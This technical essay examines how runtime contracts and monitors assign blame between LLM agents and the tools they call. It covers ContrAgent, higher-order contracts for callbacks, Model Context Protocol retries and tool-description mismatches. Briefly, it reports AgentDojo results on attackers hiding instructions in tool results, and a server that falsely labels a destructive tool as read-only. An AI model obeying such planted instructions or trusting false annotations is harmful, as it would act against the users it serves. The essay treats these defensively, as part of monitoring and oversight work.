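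Faulting every agent whose information was out of date, though simpler, would blame agents for harmless changes, such as a colleague adding a note to the order. In the same experiments, a guard that rejected any write to a record that had changed since the agent read it blocked 80% of harmless cases. The monitor should also rely on its own records of what the agent read. When the guard relied on the version number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the version the system had recorded.

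### Contracts that cover the whole run

Some obligations span several calls, such as getting approval before a refund. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks these with assume-guarantee contracts on the trace. In these contracts, the agent makes the guarantee, and the assumption covers its environment, which includes tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. This reverses the roles in the refund tool's contract, so a bad tool result can release the agent from its guarantee.

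The contracts use simple tests, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether a result matches a pattern, or whether an amount exceeds a limit. Temporal logic combines the tests with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One of the paper's examples requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42:

(no refund until approval) and always (refund → amount ≤ 42)

A language model drafts the formulas from policy documents, and people review them. Each assumption and each guarantee corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one action at a time. To save work, ContrAgent keeps a formula for what remains to be satisfied and updates it after each event, instead of building the whole automaton.

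Each contract has one of three verdicts at any point in the run. In their definitions, a condition has failed permanently if no continuation of the trace could make it true:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed permanently.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee has failed permanently, and the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has failed permanently, though an obligation may still be pending.

If the assumption held, any obligation still pending when the run ends, such as a confirmation the agent never sent, becomes a FAIL. During a live run, ContrAgent blocks a call that would break a guarantee and gives the agent the reason. It can also replay a finished trace and score it.

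The order of these definitions matters. Suppose a contract assumes that the policy service never returns an invalid authorization and guarantees that no refund exceeds 42. ContrAgent replays this trace:

| Step | Event | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the policy and gets a valid authorization | Intact | Intact | ACTIVE |
| 2 | The agent refunds 50 | Intact | Failed permanently | FAIL |
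| 3 | The agent looks up the policy again and gets an invalid authorization | Failed permanently | Failed permanently | IDLE |

ContrAgent returns IDLE when an assumption fails, regardless of whether the guarantee was violated. The final verdict on this trace is therefore IDLE, and the refund at step 2 does not count as a violation, even though the invalid authorization at step 3 cannot have caused it. In a live run ContrAgent would have blocked the refund, so the problem arises when it scores recordings, which is what an auditor would use it for. The paper's proof that live and replayed verdicts agree covers only traces in which the assumption holds throughout.

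Abadi and Lamport had found this flaw in the plain "assumption implies guarantee" form decades earlier. Their *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) fixes it by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. In the example, the assumption held through step 2, so the guarantee had to hold through step 3. The agent broke it at step 2, which violates the contract regardless of what happens later. An auditor using ContrAgent could get much the same effect by keeping the verdict from every step and looking for the first one that is not ACTIVE. The refund tool's contract avoids the problem because its precondition concerns only the state at the time of the call.

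Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, mostly with older models. On SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent left undone from 32% to 98%. Success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. A second language model that reviewed each call was equally safe but cut success on permitted tasks to 24%. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in tool results, replaying recorded GPT-4o runs with the contracts lowered the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. Contracts learned from the attacks lowered it to 0.79%, but this was not a fair test because they were tested on those same attacks.

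On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe ones, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Results on the fourth benchmark, tau2-bench, show that a verdict can depend heavily on a minor rule. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. This was mostly due to a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

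These benchmarks measure how well ContrAgent finds or prevents the agent's violations. They don't test whether it divides fault correctly between the agent and its environment.

### When the precondition check is wrong

The blame table assumes that the monitor's checks are correct, but they may not be. Suppose a monitor correctly finds 1,000 broken postconditions, 300 of which followed a broken precondition. Its precondition check misses 20% of those 300 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 700.

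| Actual precondition | Monitor blames the tool | Monitor blames the caller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 60 (wrong) | 240 | 300 |
| Held | 665 | 35 (wrong) | 700 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

Of the 725 verdicts against the tool, 60 (8.3%) are wrong because the check missed a breach by the caller. Of the 275 against the caller, 35 (12.7%) are wrong because the check raised a false alarm on a valid call. Verdicts against the caller are less reliable here, even though the check's miss rate is four times its false alarm rate, because there are more valid calls than breaches.

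The share of wrong verdicts also depends on how often the caller breaks preconditions. A careful agent breaks fewer, so a larger share of the verdicts against it are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 failures followed a broken precondition, the same check would catch 80 of them and raise 45 false alarms. Then 36% of the verdicts against the caller would be wrong, compared with 2.3% of those against the tool.

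Reported error rates vary widely. On recorded SOPBench runs, Xiao and colleagues caught 75.1% of unsafe traces, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe traces for 19 of 23 models. Zheng and colleagues cite monitors of recorded traces that raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. These rates apply to whole runs, so they are only a rough guide to error rates for single preconditions. If the check in the original example had a false-alarm rate of 29.3%, it would blame the caller wrongly 205 times and correctly 240 times, so 46% of its findings against the caller would be wrong.

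## What changes when a tool can call the agent back?

An order number and an amount are plain data, so a monitor can check both before `issue_refund` runs. Some tools also need input from the agent partway through a call. Suppose the shop's `bulk_update(records, approve)` tool corrects customers' addresses. The agent sends a list of customer numbers and a function, `approve`, which passes a record to the agent's model and returns the model's decision. The tool calls `approve` on each record before changing it. This makes `approve` a callback, which is a function that one program gives another to call later. A contract on a callback, or on any other value that a program can call later, is a higher-order contract.

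The contract for `bulk_update` has four clauses:

- The customer numbers exist.
- The tool calls `approve` only on records whose customers have consented to an outside review, and skips the rest.
- `approve` returns "yes" or "no".
- The tool changes exactly the records that got a "yes", and its report lists them.

Meyer's rule makes the agent responsible for the customer numbers and the tool for the changes and the report. Responsibility for the two clauses about `approve` is less obvious, because the agent supplies that function and the tool calls it.

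### Why a monitor cannot check a callback in advance

To verify `approve` when the agent hands it over, a monitor would have to prove that it answers "yes" or "no" for every record the tool might send. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, and a few trial runs would not prove it. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, give the example of a function that returns 50 or 5,000 depending on a condition elsewhere in the program, so it stays within a limit of 99 only while that condition holds. A callback that calls a language model is at least as unpredictable, since it may answer "yes" to a record now and "it depends" to the same record an hour later.

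Adding checks to the lines of `bulk_update` that call `approve` would not be enough either, because the tool might pass `approve` to another routine or save it for a job that runs overnight.

Findler and Felleisen wrap the function and delay the checks until the tool calls it. The tool receives the wrapper in place of `approve`. On each call, the wrapper checks the record, passes it to `approve`, then checks the answer and returns it. The overnight job uses the same wrapped function, so the checks run there too.

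The drawback is that a breach may surface long after the agent hands over the callback. Findler and Felleisen illustrate this with a routine that stores a function and another that calls it later. A fault in the stored function stays hidden until something calls the second routine, so an error report has to give both where the breach surfaced and where the contract took effect. If an agent supplies a callback at noon and an overnight job gets "it depends" from it, the log must also record the noon handover.

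A wrapper monitors only the calls that go through it. If `bulk_update` changes a record without calling `approve`, the monitor can detect this only by comparing the customer database before and after the call to `bulk_update`.

### Two labels that swap

Each check in Findler and Felleisen's system carries two labels. In mon[p, n](contract, value), p is the party that supplies the value and n is the party that uses it. For plain data the rule is:

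mon[p, n](P, v) = v if P(v) is true, and otherwise "blame p"

For a function f with the contract A → B, where A covers the argument and B the result, the monitor builds a wrapper:

mon[p, n](A → B, f) = the function that takes x and returns mon[p, n](B, f(mon[n, p](A, x)))

The labels keep their order for a function's result and swap for its argument, because whoever uses the function supplies the argument. With `issue_refund`, the tool is p and the agent is n, so the check on the amount has the labels [agent, tool] and the check on the refund has [tool, agent]. A failed check blames the first party listed, so the agent is blamed for a bad amount and the tool for a bad refund, as in Meyer's rule.

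With a callback the labels swap twice. Let C stand for "a record with consent", Y for "yes or no" and R for "a correct report". Leaving out the customer numbers, the contract for `bulk_update` is (C → Y) → R, and the monitor works through it as follows:

1. It starts with mon[tool, agent]((C → Y) → R, `bulk_update`).
2. The agent passes in `approve`. This is an argument, so the labels swap, and the tool receives mon[agent, tool](C → Y, `approve`).
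3. The tool calls the wrapped `approve` on a record r. The record is an argument of the callback, so the labels swap back, to mon[tool, agent](C, r). If the customer has not consented, the monitor blames the tool.
4. `approve` returns an answer a. A result keeps the labels from step 2, which gives mon[agent, tool](Y, a). If the answer is "it depends", the monitor blames the agent.
5. The tool returns its report, and the monitor checks mon[tool, agent](R, report). If the report is wrong, it blames the tool.

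In step 3 the check runs before `approve`, so a record without consent never reaches the model. Findler and Felleisen's monitor stops the whole program at the first breach. Stopping halfway through a bulk update would leave some addresses changed and others not, so the shop also needs a clause about what the tool must do when a check stops it.

A quick way to find the responsible party is to count how many times a clause stands to the left of an arrow. If the number is even, the function's supplier is responsible, and if it is odd, the caller is.

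| Clause | Times left of an arrow | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The customer numbers exist | 1 | Agent |
| The submitted record has consent | 2 | Tool |
| The answer is "yes" or "no" | 1 | Agent |
| The report is correct | 0 | Tool |

Findler and Felleisen explain the rule with a function g that takes another function f, which must receive numbers above 9 and return numbers from 0 to 99. If g calls f with 0, g is at fault. If g calls f with 10 and f returns −10, whoever gave f to g is at fault.

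A callback can also cause harm while it runs. The agent behind `approve` has other tools, and it might edit the record it is supposed to be reviewing. To catch this, a contract can save a copy of the record just before the callback starts and compare it with the record just after the callback ends. The contract treats this comparison as a condition on the callback's result, so it blames the agent for any difference. Blaming the agent is safe only if nobody else edited the record in the meantime, and establishing that again requires a lock or a log of who made each change.

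### Where agents need higher-order contracts

Most tool calls can use the basic rule because they pass only plain data, such as an order number, a search phrase or a file name.

The clearest exception is a tool that asks for something during the call. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes three such requests in earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol. A server could ask the user a question, use the client's language model, or ask which folders the client made available. A request for confirmation works much like `approve`. If the user types "it depends" and the harness forwards it, that counts as the agent's breach under the contract, even though the model was not involved. The harness could have asked the user again before replying.

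Delegation creates callbacks too. Suppose the main agent delegates a backlog of complaints to a sub-agent and passes it `issue_refund`. Under the contract between the two agents, the tool is a function argument. If the sub-agent requests 60 when 50 remains, it breaches that contract. If the tool books 500 for a valid request of 50, the main agent is to blame under the same contract because it supplied the tool, and the tool is to blame under its own contract with the main agent. In practice the function has two wrappers, one for each contract, and an investigator needs the verdicts from both.

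A tool can also return something for later use, such as a script. The script is a result, so its blame labels don't swap. The tool is blamed if the script misbehaves on valid inputs, and the agent is blamed if the inputs are invalid. These checks apply only while the script runs inside a wrapper, so they are lost if the agent pastes it into a shell.

Handles are easier to check. A handle is a short code that stands for something on the server, such as a half-finished batch of updates. The tool issues the handle, and the model passes it back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement recommends handles for servers that must remember something between calls, because the July version removed sessions. A monitor can treat a handle as plain data by keeping a list of those each tool has issued. If the model miscopies one, the call that uses it breaks the tool's precondition.

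### How the protocol turned callbacks into retries

The July 2026 version of the protocol also ended requests from server to client. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to use a new pattern and calls this a breaking change. The guide for Python developers, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, summarizes the change as "Return, don't call back".

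Suppose the agent wants to update customers 11, 12 and 13, and customer 13 has not consented to a review. Under the new pattern the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent calls `bulk_update` with the three numbers.
2. The tool returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains one question about customer 11, one about customer 12, and a field called `requestState`, in which the tool can store whatever it needs to continue.
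3. The harness gets the answers from the user or the model.
4. The harness sends the original call again, with the answers and an exact copy of `requestState`.
5. The tool changes the approved records and returns a result of type `complete`.

Every message here is plain data. The higher-order call has become two ordinary ones, and the basic rule covers both. Each duty moves to a new place but stays with the same party:

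| Duty | With a callback | With a retry | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about customers who consented | Argument of `approve` | Result of the first call | Tool |
| Answer "yes" or "no" | Result of `approve` | Argument of the second call | Agent |
| Return the tool's stored state unchanged | Does not arise | Argument of the second call | Agent |
| Change exactly the approved records | Result of `bulk_update` | Result of the second call | Tool |

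The duty about stored state is new because that state now passes through the agent. Model Context Protocol rules forbid the client from inspecting or modifying `requestState`. If the second call arrives with damaged state, either the tool issued it damaged or the harness damaged it. A monitor that kept the first result can determine which by comparing the two.

The monitor also has to recognise that the two calls belong together. The protocol treats them as independent requests and requires different identifiers, so a monitor that pairs messages by identifier alone would treat the second call as new and could not check its answers against the questions. If customer 12 withdraws consent after the tool asks its question, the tool has to detect this before it writes, just as the refund tool should check the remainder when it writes.

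A resumed call is also a retry, so the tool may act twice. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter article, quotes guidance from the NSA that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A sensible extra clause in the contract would forbid the tool to change anything before it has the answers. That suits the uses the database company Supabase has in mind, which are confirming the cost of a new project before creating it and confirming a query that would delete data. If a tool responds to a repeated idempotency key by replaying its first reply, it will ask the same questions forever, so the key should prevent repeated effects but still let the tool give a new reply.

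If the user never answers, no call remains open, because the first call ended properly with a question. Nobody has breached the contract unless it sets a deadline for the second call.

Callbacks still exist inside the harness. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, a developer registers a function to handle questions, and the protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that the client then answers and resends the call automatically. The handler and the library both belong to the agent, so the tool's contract does not need to distinguish between them.

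Through a Model Context Protocol feature called sampling, a tool can get an answer from the agent's model, and the agent can be at fault if that answer is bad. The protocol's changelog deprecates sampling and advises developers to connect to a model provider directly. Responsibility for a bad answer may then shift from the agent to the tool, because the tool calls its own model.

### Blame requires control

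A monitor can follow a consistent rule and still blame the wrong party. Suppose a monitor doesn't swap labels and always blames the owner of the function whose contract failed. When `bulk_update` submits a record without consent, the contract on the agent's `approve` function fails, so the monitor blames the agent, even though the agent didn't choose which records the tool submitted.

*Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) sets out the criterion that a monitor may blame a party only if that party controlled how the value reached the failed check.

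To test a monitor against this criterion, Dimoulas and colleagues track control separately from blame. Each value carries a list of its owners, which starts with the component that created it and grows each time the value crosses into a new component. Each basic clause carries the names of the parties responsible for it. Blame is correct if, at every check, the party the monitor would blame is both the value's latest owner and one of the parties responsible for the clause. Using this method, they found that one published way of checking contracts that relate a function's result to its argument sometimes blamed the wrong component. Their version adds a third label, for the contract itself.

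By this definition, correct blame falls on the last party that could have kept a bad value out of the check, even if the original mistake happened several steps earlier. In the earlier example, the agent asked for a refund of 60 because a lookup tool had given it a remainder of 60. Blaming the agent is correct because it put that number into the refund call. If the agent lists customer 13 and the tool then submits that record to `approve`, the blame belongs to the tool. Although the number came from the agent, the tool could have skipped the record and had a duty to do so.

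### Watching every channel

In *Complete Monitors for Behavioral Contracts* (2012), Dimoulas, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen point out that a monitor that checks nothing satisfies correct blame, because it never blames anyone wrongly. They propose a stronger standard, complete monitoring, which also requires that no component use another component's value unless the value arrived through a contract.

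The formal definition of a complete monitor uses a small programming language in which a program gets stuck as soon as a component uses a value from another component that bypassed the contracts. A contract system is a complete monitor if no properly formed program can get stuck this way. This standard requires contracts to cover every such value, but it doesn't require them to check anything useful. Even an empty contract counts, so a gateway that merely wrapped everything passing between an agent and its tools could meet the standard.

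Agents and tools often share data that both can change. Suppose the agent writes its decisions to `decisions.csv`, and `bulk_update` reads them and marks each line when it is done. The contract requires every decision to be "yes" or "no". Because both parties read and write the file, neither is permanently the supplier or the user. Dimoulas and colleagues solve this problem for a shared memory cell by making every party responsible for the clause in both roles and putting a guard on every read and write. A write sends a value in the opposite direction from a read, so the guard swaps the supplier and user labels for a write, and the writer is blamed if the new content breaks the contract.

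The guards work because the programming language controls all access to its memory. An open shell removes that control, and once a channel is unwatched, correct blame can fail as well. Suppose the tool marks a line as done through the guard, and the agent then runs a cleanup script in the shell that shortens every "yes" to "y". The check fails at the next read. The guard's log lists the tool as the last writer, so the monitor blames the tool for a value it never wrote.

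The monitor could at least detect the gap by storing a fingerprint of the file after each guarded write and comparing it with the file's fingerprint at the next read. If the two differ, something bypassed the guard, and the right verdict is "unknown". Identifying the process responsible requires an operating system that logs each process's writes, and preventing the bypass requires one that lets only the guard access the file. Checking the text of shell commands is no substitute, because predicting what an arbitrary script will do is as hard as predicting what a callback will return.

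Ordinary arguments can also carry unchecked values. *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types* (Greenman, Felleisen and Dimoulas, 2019) describes a version of Python that checks only the outermost structure of a value. In one example, a web request takes a pair of decimal numbers as its timeout. A program supplies a pair that contains the word "zero", and the check confirms only that it is a pair. The error appears later inside the library that makes the request, although the library is not at fault. A tool schema that requires a list without describing its items leaves the same gap.

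A monitor that cannot be complete can name several suspects instead of one. Greenman and colleagues call a blame report sound if every party it names has owned the value, and complete if it names every party that has. Suppose the agent, the tool and a backup job can all write to `decisions.csv`, but only the agent and the backup job have touched the bad line. A report that names those two is both sound and complete. Naming the tool as well would make it unsound.

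### Can a verified tool be at fault?

In *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, Wadler and Findler studied programs that mix untyped code with typed code, which a compiler has checked for type errors. Where the two meet, a cast checks at run time that values have the declared type. A cast can fail because of the code inside it or the code around it.

Wadler (2015) gives two examples in *A complement to blame*, one with the fault inside the cast and one with the fault outside it. In the first, an untyped function should take an integer and return an integer, but it returns a boolean. In the second, untyped code passes `true` to a typed function that adds 1 to an integer. The untyped side is at fault in both. The blame theorem generalizes this result. If a cast connects a less precise type to a more precise one, blame never falls on the more precisely typed side. To prove it, Wadler defines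 when a program is safe for a particular blame label. A safe program cannot raise that label in its next step and remains safe after every step, so it never raises the label.

The result may seem obvious, since typed code should not contain type errors. A similar result holds for tools. If someone proves that `bulk_update` keeps its side of the contract with any callback, a correct monitor will blame the agent for every failed check and never the tool, however erratically the model behaves.

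However, the proof has to cover the clause in dispute. Wadler and Findler mention a function that subtracts 2 from an integer. It is well typed as a function on integers, but under a contract that requires results of at least 0, it is at fault when it receives 1 and returns −1. Similarly, a refund tool that books 500 instead of 50 can pass every type check and still violate a contract about the ledger.

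The proof must also cover everything the contract treats as part of the tool. If the shop verifies its own code but only assumes that the payment provider books each refund once, a double booking is still the tool's breach, because the provider is part of the tool. The theorem requires the casts to catch every interaction. Dimoulas and colleagues relied on this condition, called complete monitoring, when they proved a version of the theorem for programs with shared memory cells. The condition fails if the agent has a shell that can edit the tool's database.

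The specification can also be wrong. Greenman and colleagues describe an untyped library for opening web addresses, with a typed layer on top. The layer declares that the library will pass a string to a callback, but the library has always passed a structured address. When the check fails, the error message blames the library, although the declaration is wrong. Typed Racket, the language used in the example, adds the warning "assuming the contract is correct" to its message. The blame theorem includes no such warning and guarantees only that blame falls on the less thoroughly checked side, which will always be the agent when the tool is verified.

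A developer can give the agent's side some of the same protection with little work. The harness is an ordinary program, so the developer can write it to return only "yes" or "no", for instance by asking the model up to three times and then answering "no", and can verify that it does so. After that, no monitor can correctly blame the agent for a malformed answer, even though nobody has verified the model. The contract for `bulk_update` doesn't cover whether "yes" was the right decision.

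### Messages that do not wait for an answer

So far, each caller has waited for a result. Agents that work in teams often send a message and continue working, and the reply may not come from the recipient. The actor model is a standard way to describe such systems. It consists of separate processes, called actors, that share no memory and communicate only by sending messages without waiting for a reply.

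*Blame-Correct Support for Receiver Properties in Recursively-Structured Actor Contracts* (Vandenbogaerde, Stiévenart and De Roover, 2024) extends contracts to actors. In its main example, a client sends a request to a router, the router forwards it to one of several media services, and that service should reply straight to the client. A contract on the router covers the whole chain. It can state what the request must contain, who must receive it next, and what that receiver must send in turn.

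Suppose the service sends its reply to the wrong actor. The service made the mistake, but Vandenbogaerde and colleagues blame the router, because the router offered the contract and chose the service. The client dealt only with the router and may have no information about the service. To assign blame this way, the monitor attaches the router's blame label to the messages as they travel. If the router and the service had separate contracts, the monitor would blame the service instead.

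The two verdicts are useful to different parties. If the shop's agent sends a refund request to a payments tool, which passes it to a bank's agent, the shop wants to know whether the payments tool met its contract, and the company behind the tool wants to know whether the bank's agent did the same. This applies Meyer's subcontracting rule to messages, and it requires a separate contract for each relationship.

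Contracts of this kind can also detect a missing reply. In another of their examples, a client asks a server to double a number. If the client sends the word "wrong" instead, the monitor blames the client. When the server finishes processing a request, the monitor compares the messages the server sent with those the contract required, and blames the server if it received a valid number but sent nothing back. A client with several open requests can attach an identifier to each one, and the contract can require the reply to repeat it.

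Vandenbogaerde and colleagues prove that blame in their system is correct in the 2011 sense, because the accused party always owns what the monitor is checking. When a reply is missing, the monitor checks the record of messages the accused has sent. This check runs only when the server finishes with the request, so the monitor never blames a server that hangs forever unless someone adds a deadline.

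Their monitor is part of the language the actors are written in, an extension of Scheme, whereas most agent tools are outside services written in many languages. They note that the monitor could also be a separate program, because it checks only what an actor communicates and not its internal state. An earlier system, Whip, already uses a separate adapter to check the messages of web services, which it treats as black boxes, but its contracts cannot require a service to forward a request.

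Lost messages are a harder problem. In Vandenbogaerde and colleagues' model, sending a message puts it directly into the receiver's mailbox, so nothing gets lost. On a real network, a reply may be lost after the server sends it. A monitor next to the server then detects the reply and clears the server, while a monitor next to the client detects no reply and blames the server. An investigator needs the logs from both ends to tell a lost reply from one that the server never sent.

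## What if the contract itself is wrong, vague or missing?

Suppose the shop has a tool, `total_refunds(query)`, that adds up a month's refunds. The agent passes it a function, `query`, that reads the ledger, and the database allows at most 100 rows per query. The tool reads in batches of 100 and returns the correct total. The postcondition requires the total to match the ledger, so its check also calls `query`, but the contract's author wrote it to request all 1,000 rows at once. Only the contract's own code breaks the limit, since the agent supplied a working function and the tool used it properly.

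### Lax, picky and indy checking

Dimoulas and colleagues compare three ways to run a postcondition that uses the caller's argument:

| Method | Does the 100-row limit apply inside the postcondition? | Verdict on the oversized query |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | No | None |
| Picky | Yes | Tool in breach |
| Indy | Yes | Contract in breach |

Picky checking blames the tool because the tool is the party that normally calls `query`. Indy checking treats the contract as an independent party with its own obligations.

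Lax checking leaves the contract's code unchecked, which is risky here. If the database returns only the first 100 rows for an oversized query, the check compares a correct total with an incomplete ledger, and the monitor wrongly blames the tool.

In the notation mon[p, n], p supplies a value and n uses it. Let p be the tool, n the agent and c the contract, and let A be the contract on the argument x. The tool always receives mon[n, p](A, x). The three methods differ only in what they give the postcondition:

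- lax: x
- picky: mon[n, p](A, x)
- indy: mon[n, c](A, x)

In Dimoulas and colleagues' first example, a server has a function that takes another function f and returns f(42). The client passes in a function that returns whatever it receives. The contract requires f to receive and return positive numbers, and its postcondition is f(0) > −1. The postcondition misuses f by calling it with 0, which is not positive.

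1. Under lax checking, the server computes f(42) = 42. The postcondition computes f(0) = 0, which is greater than −1, so the program returns 42.
2. Under picky checking, f carries the labels [client, server] inside the postcondition. They swap for its argument, so the check on 0 has the labels [server, client]. It fails and blames the server, which only ever called f with 42.
3. Under indy checking, f carries the labels [client, contract]. The check on 0 has the labels [contract, client], so it blames the contract.

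In a second example, the same faulty postcondition applies to a function that the client supplies, and picky checking blames the client.

Dimoulas and colleagues prove that lax and indy checking blame only parties that controlled how the value reached the failed check, whereas picky checking sometimes blames other parties. Indy checking reports an error exactly when picky checking does, though it may blame a different party. The proof for lax checking doesn't rule out wrong verdicts. In the refund example, the tool controlled the total it returned, so the wrong verdict against it still counts as correct blame.

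Indy checking catches a contract that misuses a value, but not one with the wrong rule. If the author writes amount < remainder instead of amount ≤ remainder, the contract forbids full refunds. An agent that asks for the full 50 breaks the precondition, and all three methods blame the agent. The monitor can't detect the mistake because the check runs without error and there is no other record of what the author meant. A person reviewing the log might still notice that every full refund fails, whichever agent requests it.

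### Contracts from the provider and from the deployer

The contract author is often one of the two parties, so Dimoulas and colleagues give the contract that party's label. Their +indy version counts the contract as the server's code, and their −indy version counts it as the client's. In their first example, +indy blames the server and −indy blames the client.

Both versions correspond to features of the Racket programming language. A module can attach contracts to the functions it exports, which makes the contracts part of the server. It can also attach contracts to what it imports. Typed Racket does this when typed code uses an untyped module, on the assumption that nobody will change the untyped module. A company that deploys an agent with an outside tool similarly can't edit the tool and has to write any extra checks itself.

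| Who wrote the contract | Version | Party blamed for a faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's provider, who publishes it with the tool | +indy | Tool |
| The deployer, who adds it on the agent's side | −indy | Agent |
| Someone else, such as an industry group | indy | Contract author |

The middle row can mislead, because the model and harness may have behaved correctly while the deployer's check failed. Someone who saw only "agent in breach" in the log would look for a mistake in the agent. It is safer to give the contract its own label in the log and record separately which company wrote it.

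### Can a tool's description serve as its contract?

A tool's schemas can't express a condition such as "at most the remainder", so an investigator often has only the plain-language description to go by. The description can replace a contract only if it matches what the code does.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. Its checker collects the code that each tool can reach within three levels of function calls. It then prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two separate questions, first whether the description is consistent with that code and then whether it is inconsistent. A further prompt settles disagreements. The checker uses both questions because the wording biases the answer. On real tools, using only the first question caught just 47% of the mismatches, while using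 only the second caught all of them but raised many false alarms.

The checker found at least one mismatch on 775 servers, or 35%. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 with a usable description. Another 2,170 tools had no description. One likely reason is that the protocol's Python library can copy the description from a comment in the code, so a developer who leaves out the comment publishes a tool without a description.

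To measure the error rate, Shi and colleagues checked 400 tools by hand, 200 that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the passed tools were inconsistent, which gives a precision of 96% and a recall of 97.5%. This recall is too high for the full dataset, where the checker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If 2.5% of the 15,123 passed tools are inconsistent, the checker missed about 380 and found about 83% of the inconsistent tools. The true share of inconsistent descriptions would then be about 13%. That estimate is rough because it depends on just five misses.

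The most common problem, found in 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised more than the code delivered. If the description is the contract, one tool for submitting orders to a financial exchange was clearly in breach, because its description said it would ask the user for explicit approval first, but its code submitted the order directly.

Undisclosed side effects, which made up 24.8% of cases, are harder to judge. One tool's description mentions only saving generated code to a file, but the tool also makes the file executable. It does save the file, so it breaks the contract only if the contract also forbids other changes. The refund contract has such a clause for the ledger, but that clause would not forbid the tool from also emailing the customer.

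Some descriptions are too vague to violate. For example, "Process some data" is the whole description of a tool that inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. Vague descriptions were also the hardest mismatch for the checker to detect. It found 26 of 40 artificial examples, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other type.

An older and less certain measurement covers more servers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and had GPT-4o mini compare descriptions with code and sort the problems into categories. They report that descriptions gave wrong parameter meanings on 3,449 servers, left out return values on 3,093 and left out side effects on 773. They give no error rate for these labels and refer to the same counts sometimes as servers and sometimes as individual cases.

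A contract that gets a parameter's meaning wrong can change the verdict on a call. Suppose the description of `issue_refund` gives the amount in dollars, but the code reads it as cents. An agent asks for 20 and the customer receives 20 cents. Under a contract based on the description, the tool is in breach. A contract copied from the code can't reveal the code's mistakes, so it would treat the call as a valid request for 20 cents, which the tool paid, and find no breach.

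Providers also have a reason to make descriptions attractive. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a choice of five real servers with similar functions, and rewrote one server's description to be accurate and complete. Over 1,000 requests in ten areas, the model chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They did not test false claims, but a provider could presumably gain from those too if nobody enforced the description.

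Even when a tool's description is correct, the tool may not follow it during a run. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), a study of 833 fault reports, describes servers that accept a setting but don't enforce it. A refund tool with this fault might accept a cap of 15 but pay 20. To catch this, a monitor would need to check the amount paid.

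### Why clients must distrust annotations

The protocol also lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no annotations: whether it only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to call again with the same arguments, and whether it interacts with the outside world. These look more like contract clauses than free text does, but the protocol defines them as hints. Model Context Protocol's developer reference, *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

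A server can supply false annotations about its tools. In a blog post about annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. A client that relies on the annotation might skip the confirmation prompt that could have prevented the deletion. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The final rules let each client choose how much weight to give an annotation, based on the information it has about the server.

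The same post proposes a test for new annotations: "Is it a hint or a contract?" If an annotation is useful only when it is true, something else, such as access controls or a sandbox, has to enforce it. Annotations also can't show how tools interact. A tool that searches emails is more dangerous when the agent also has a tool that can send data to strangers.

A deployer can still hold a server to its annotations. Suppose a provider marks `issue_refund` as safe to repeat, a harness retries a call because of this, and the customer gets two refunds. If the contract includes the annotation as a clause, the tool is in breach. Otherwise, the provider can point out that the protocol never guaranteed the annotation. The deployer should therefore include the clause and still require an idempotency key, because a finding against the provider doesn't recover the money.

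### Learning contracts from tools' behaviour

Writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to write these contracts from the tools' names, descriptions, schemas, documentation and recorded runs. Each contract lists what a tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event requires an event identifier and produces an updated event.

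Babu and Iyer tested the method on 100 artificial tools with known contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, using both documentation and recorded runs, and 77% of its contracts matched the known ones exactly. Its preconditions were essentially all correct, and its effects scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes missing and extra items. Many of the mismatches were therefore probably in the risk labels, which wouldn't affect blame.

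The recorded runs helped because documentation sometimes omits what the next tool needs. For example, the documentation for a calendar search describes its output as a list of events, but the tool that updates an event needs one event's identifier. Babu and Iyer used the contracts in a filter that shows an agent only the tools it needs next. The filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of steps with contracts from documentation alone, and at every step with recorded runs.

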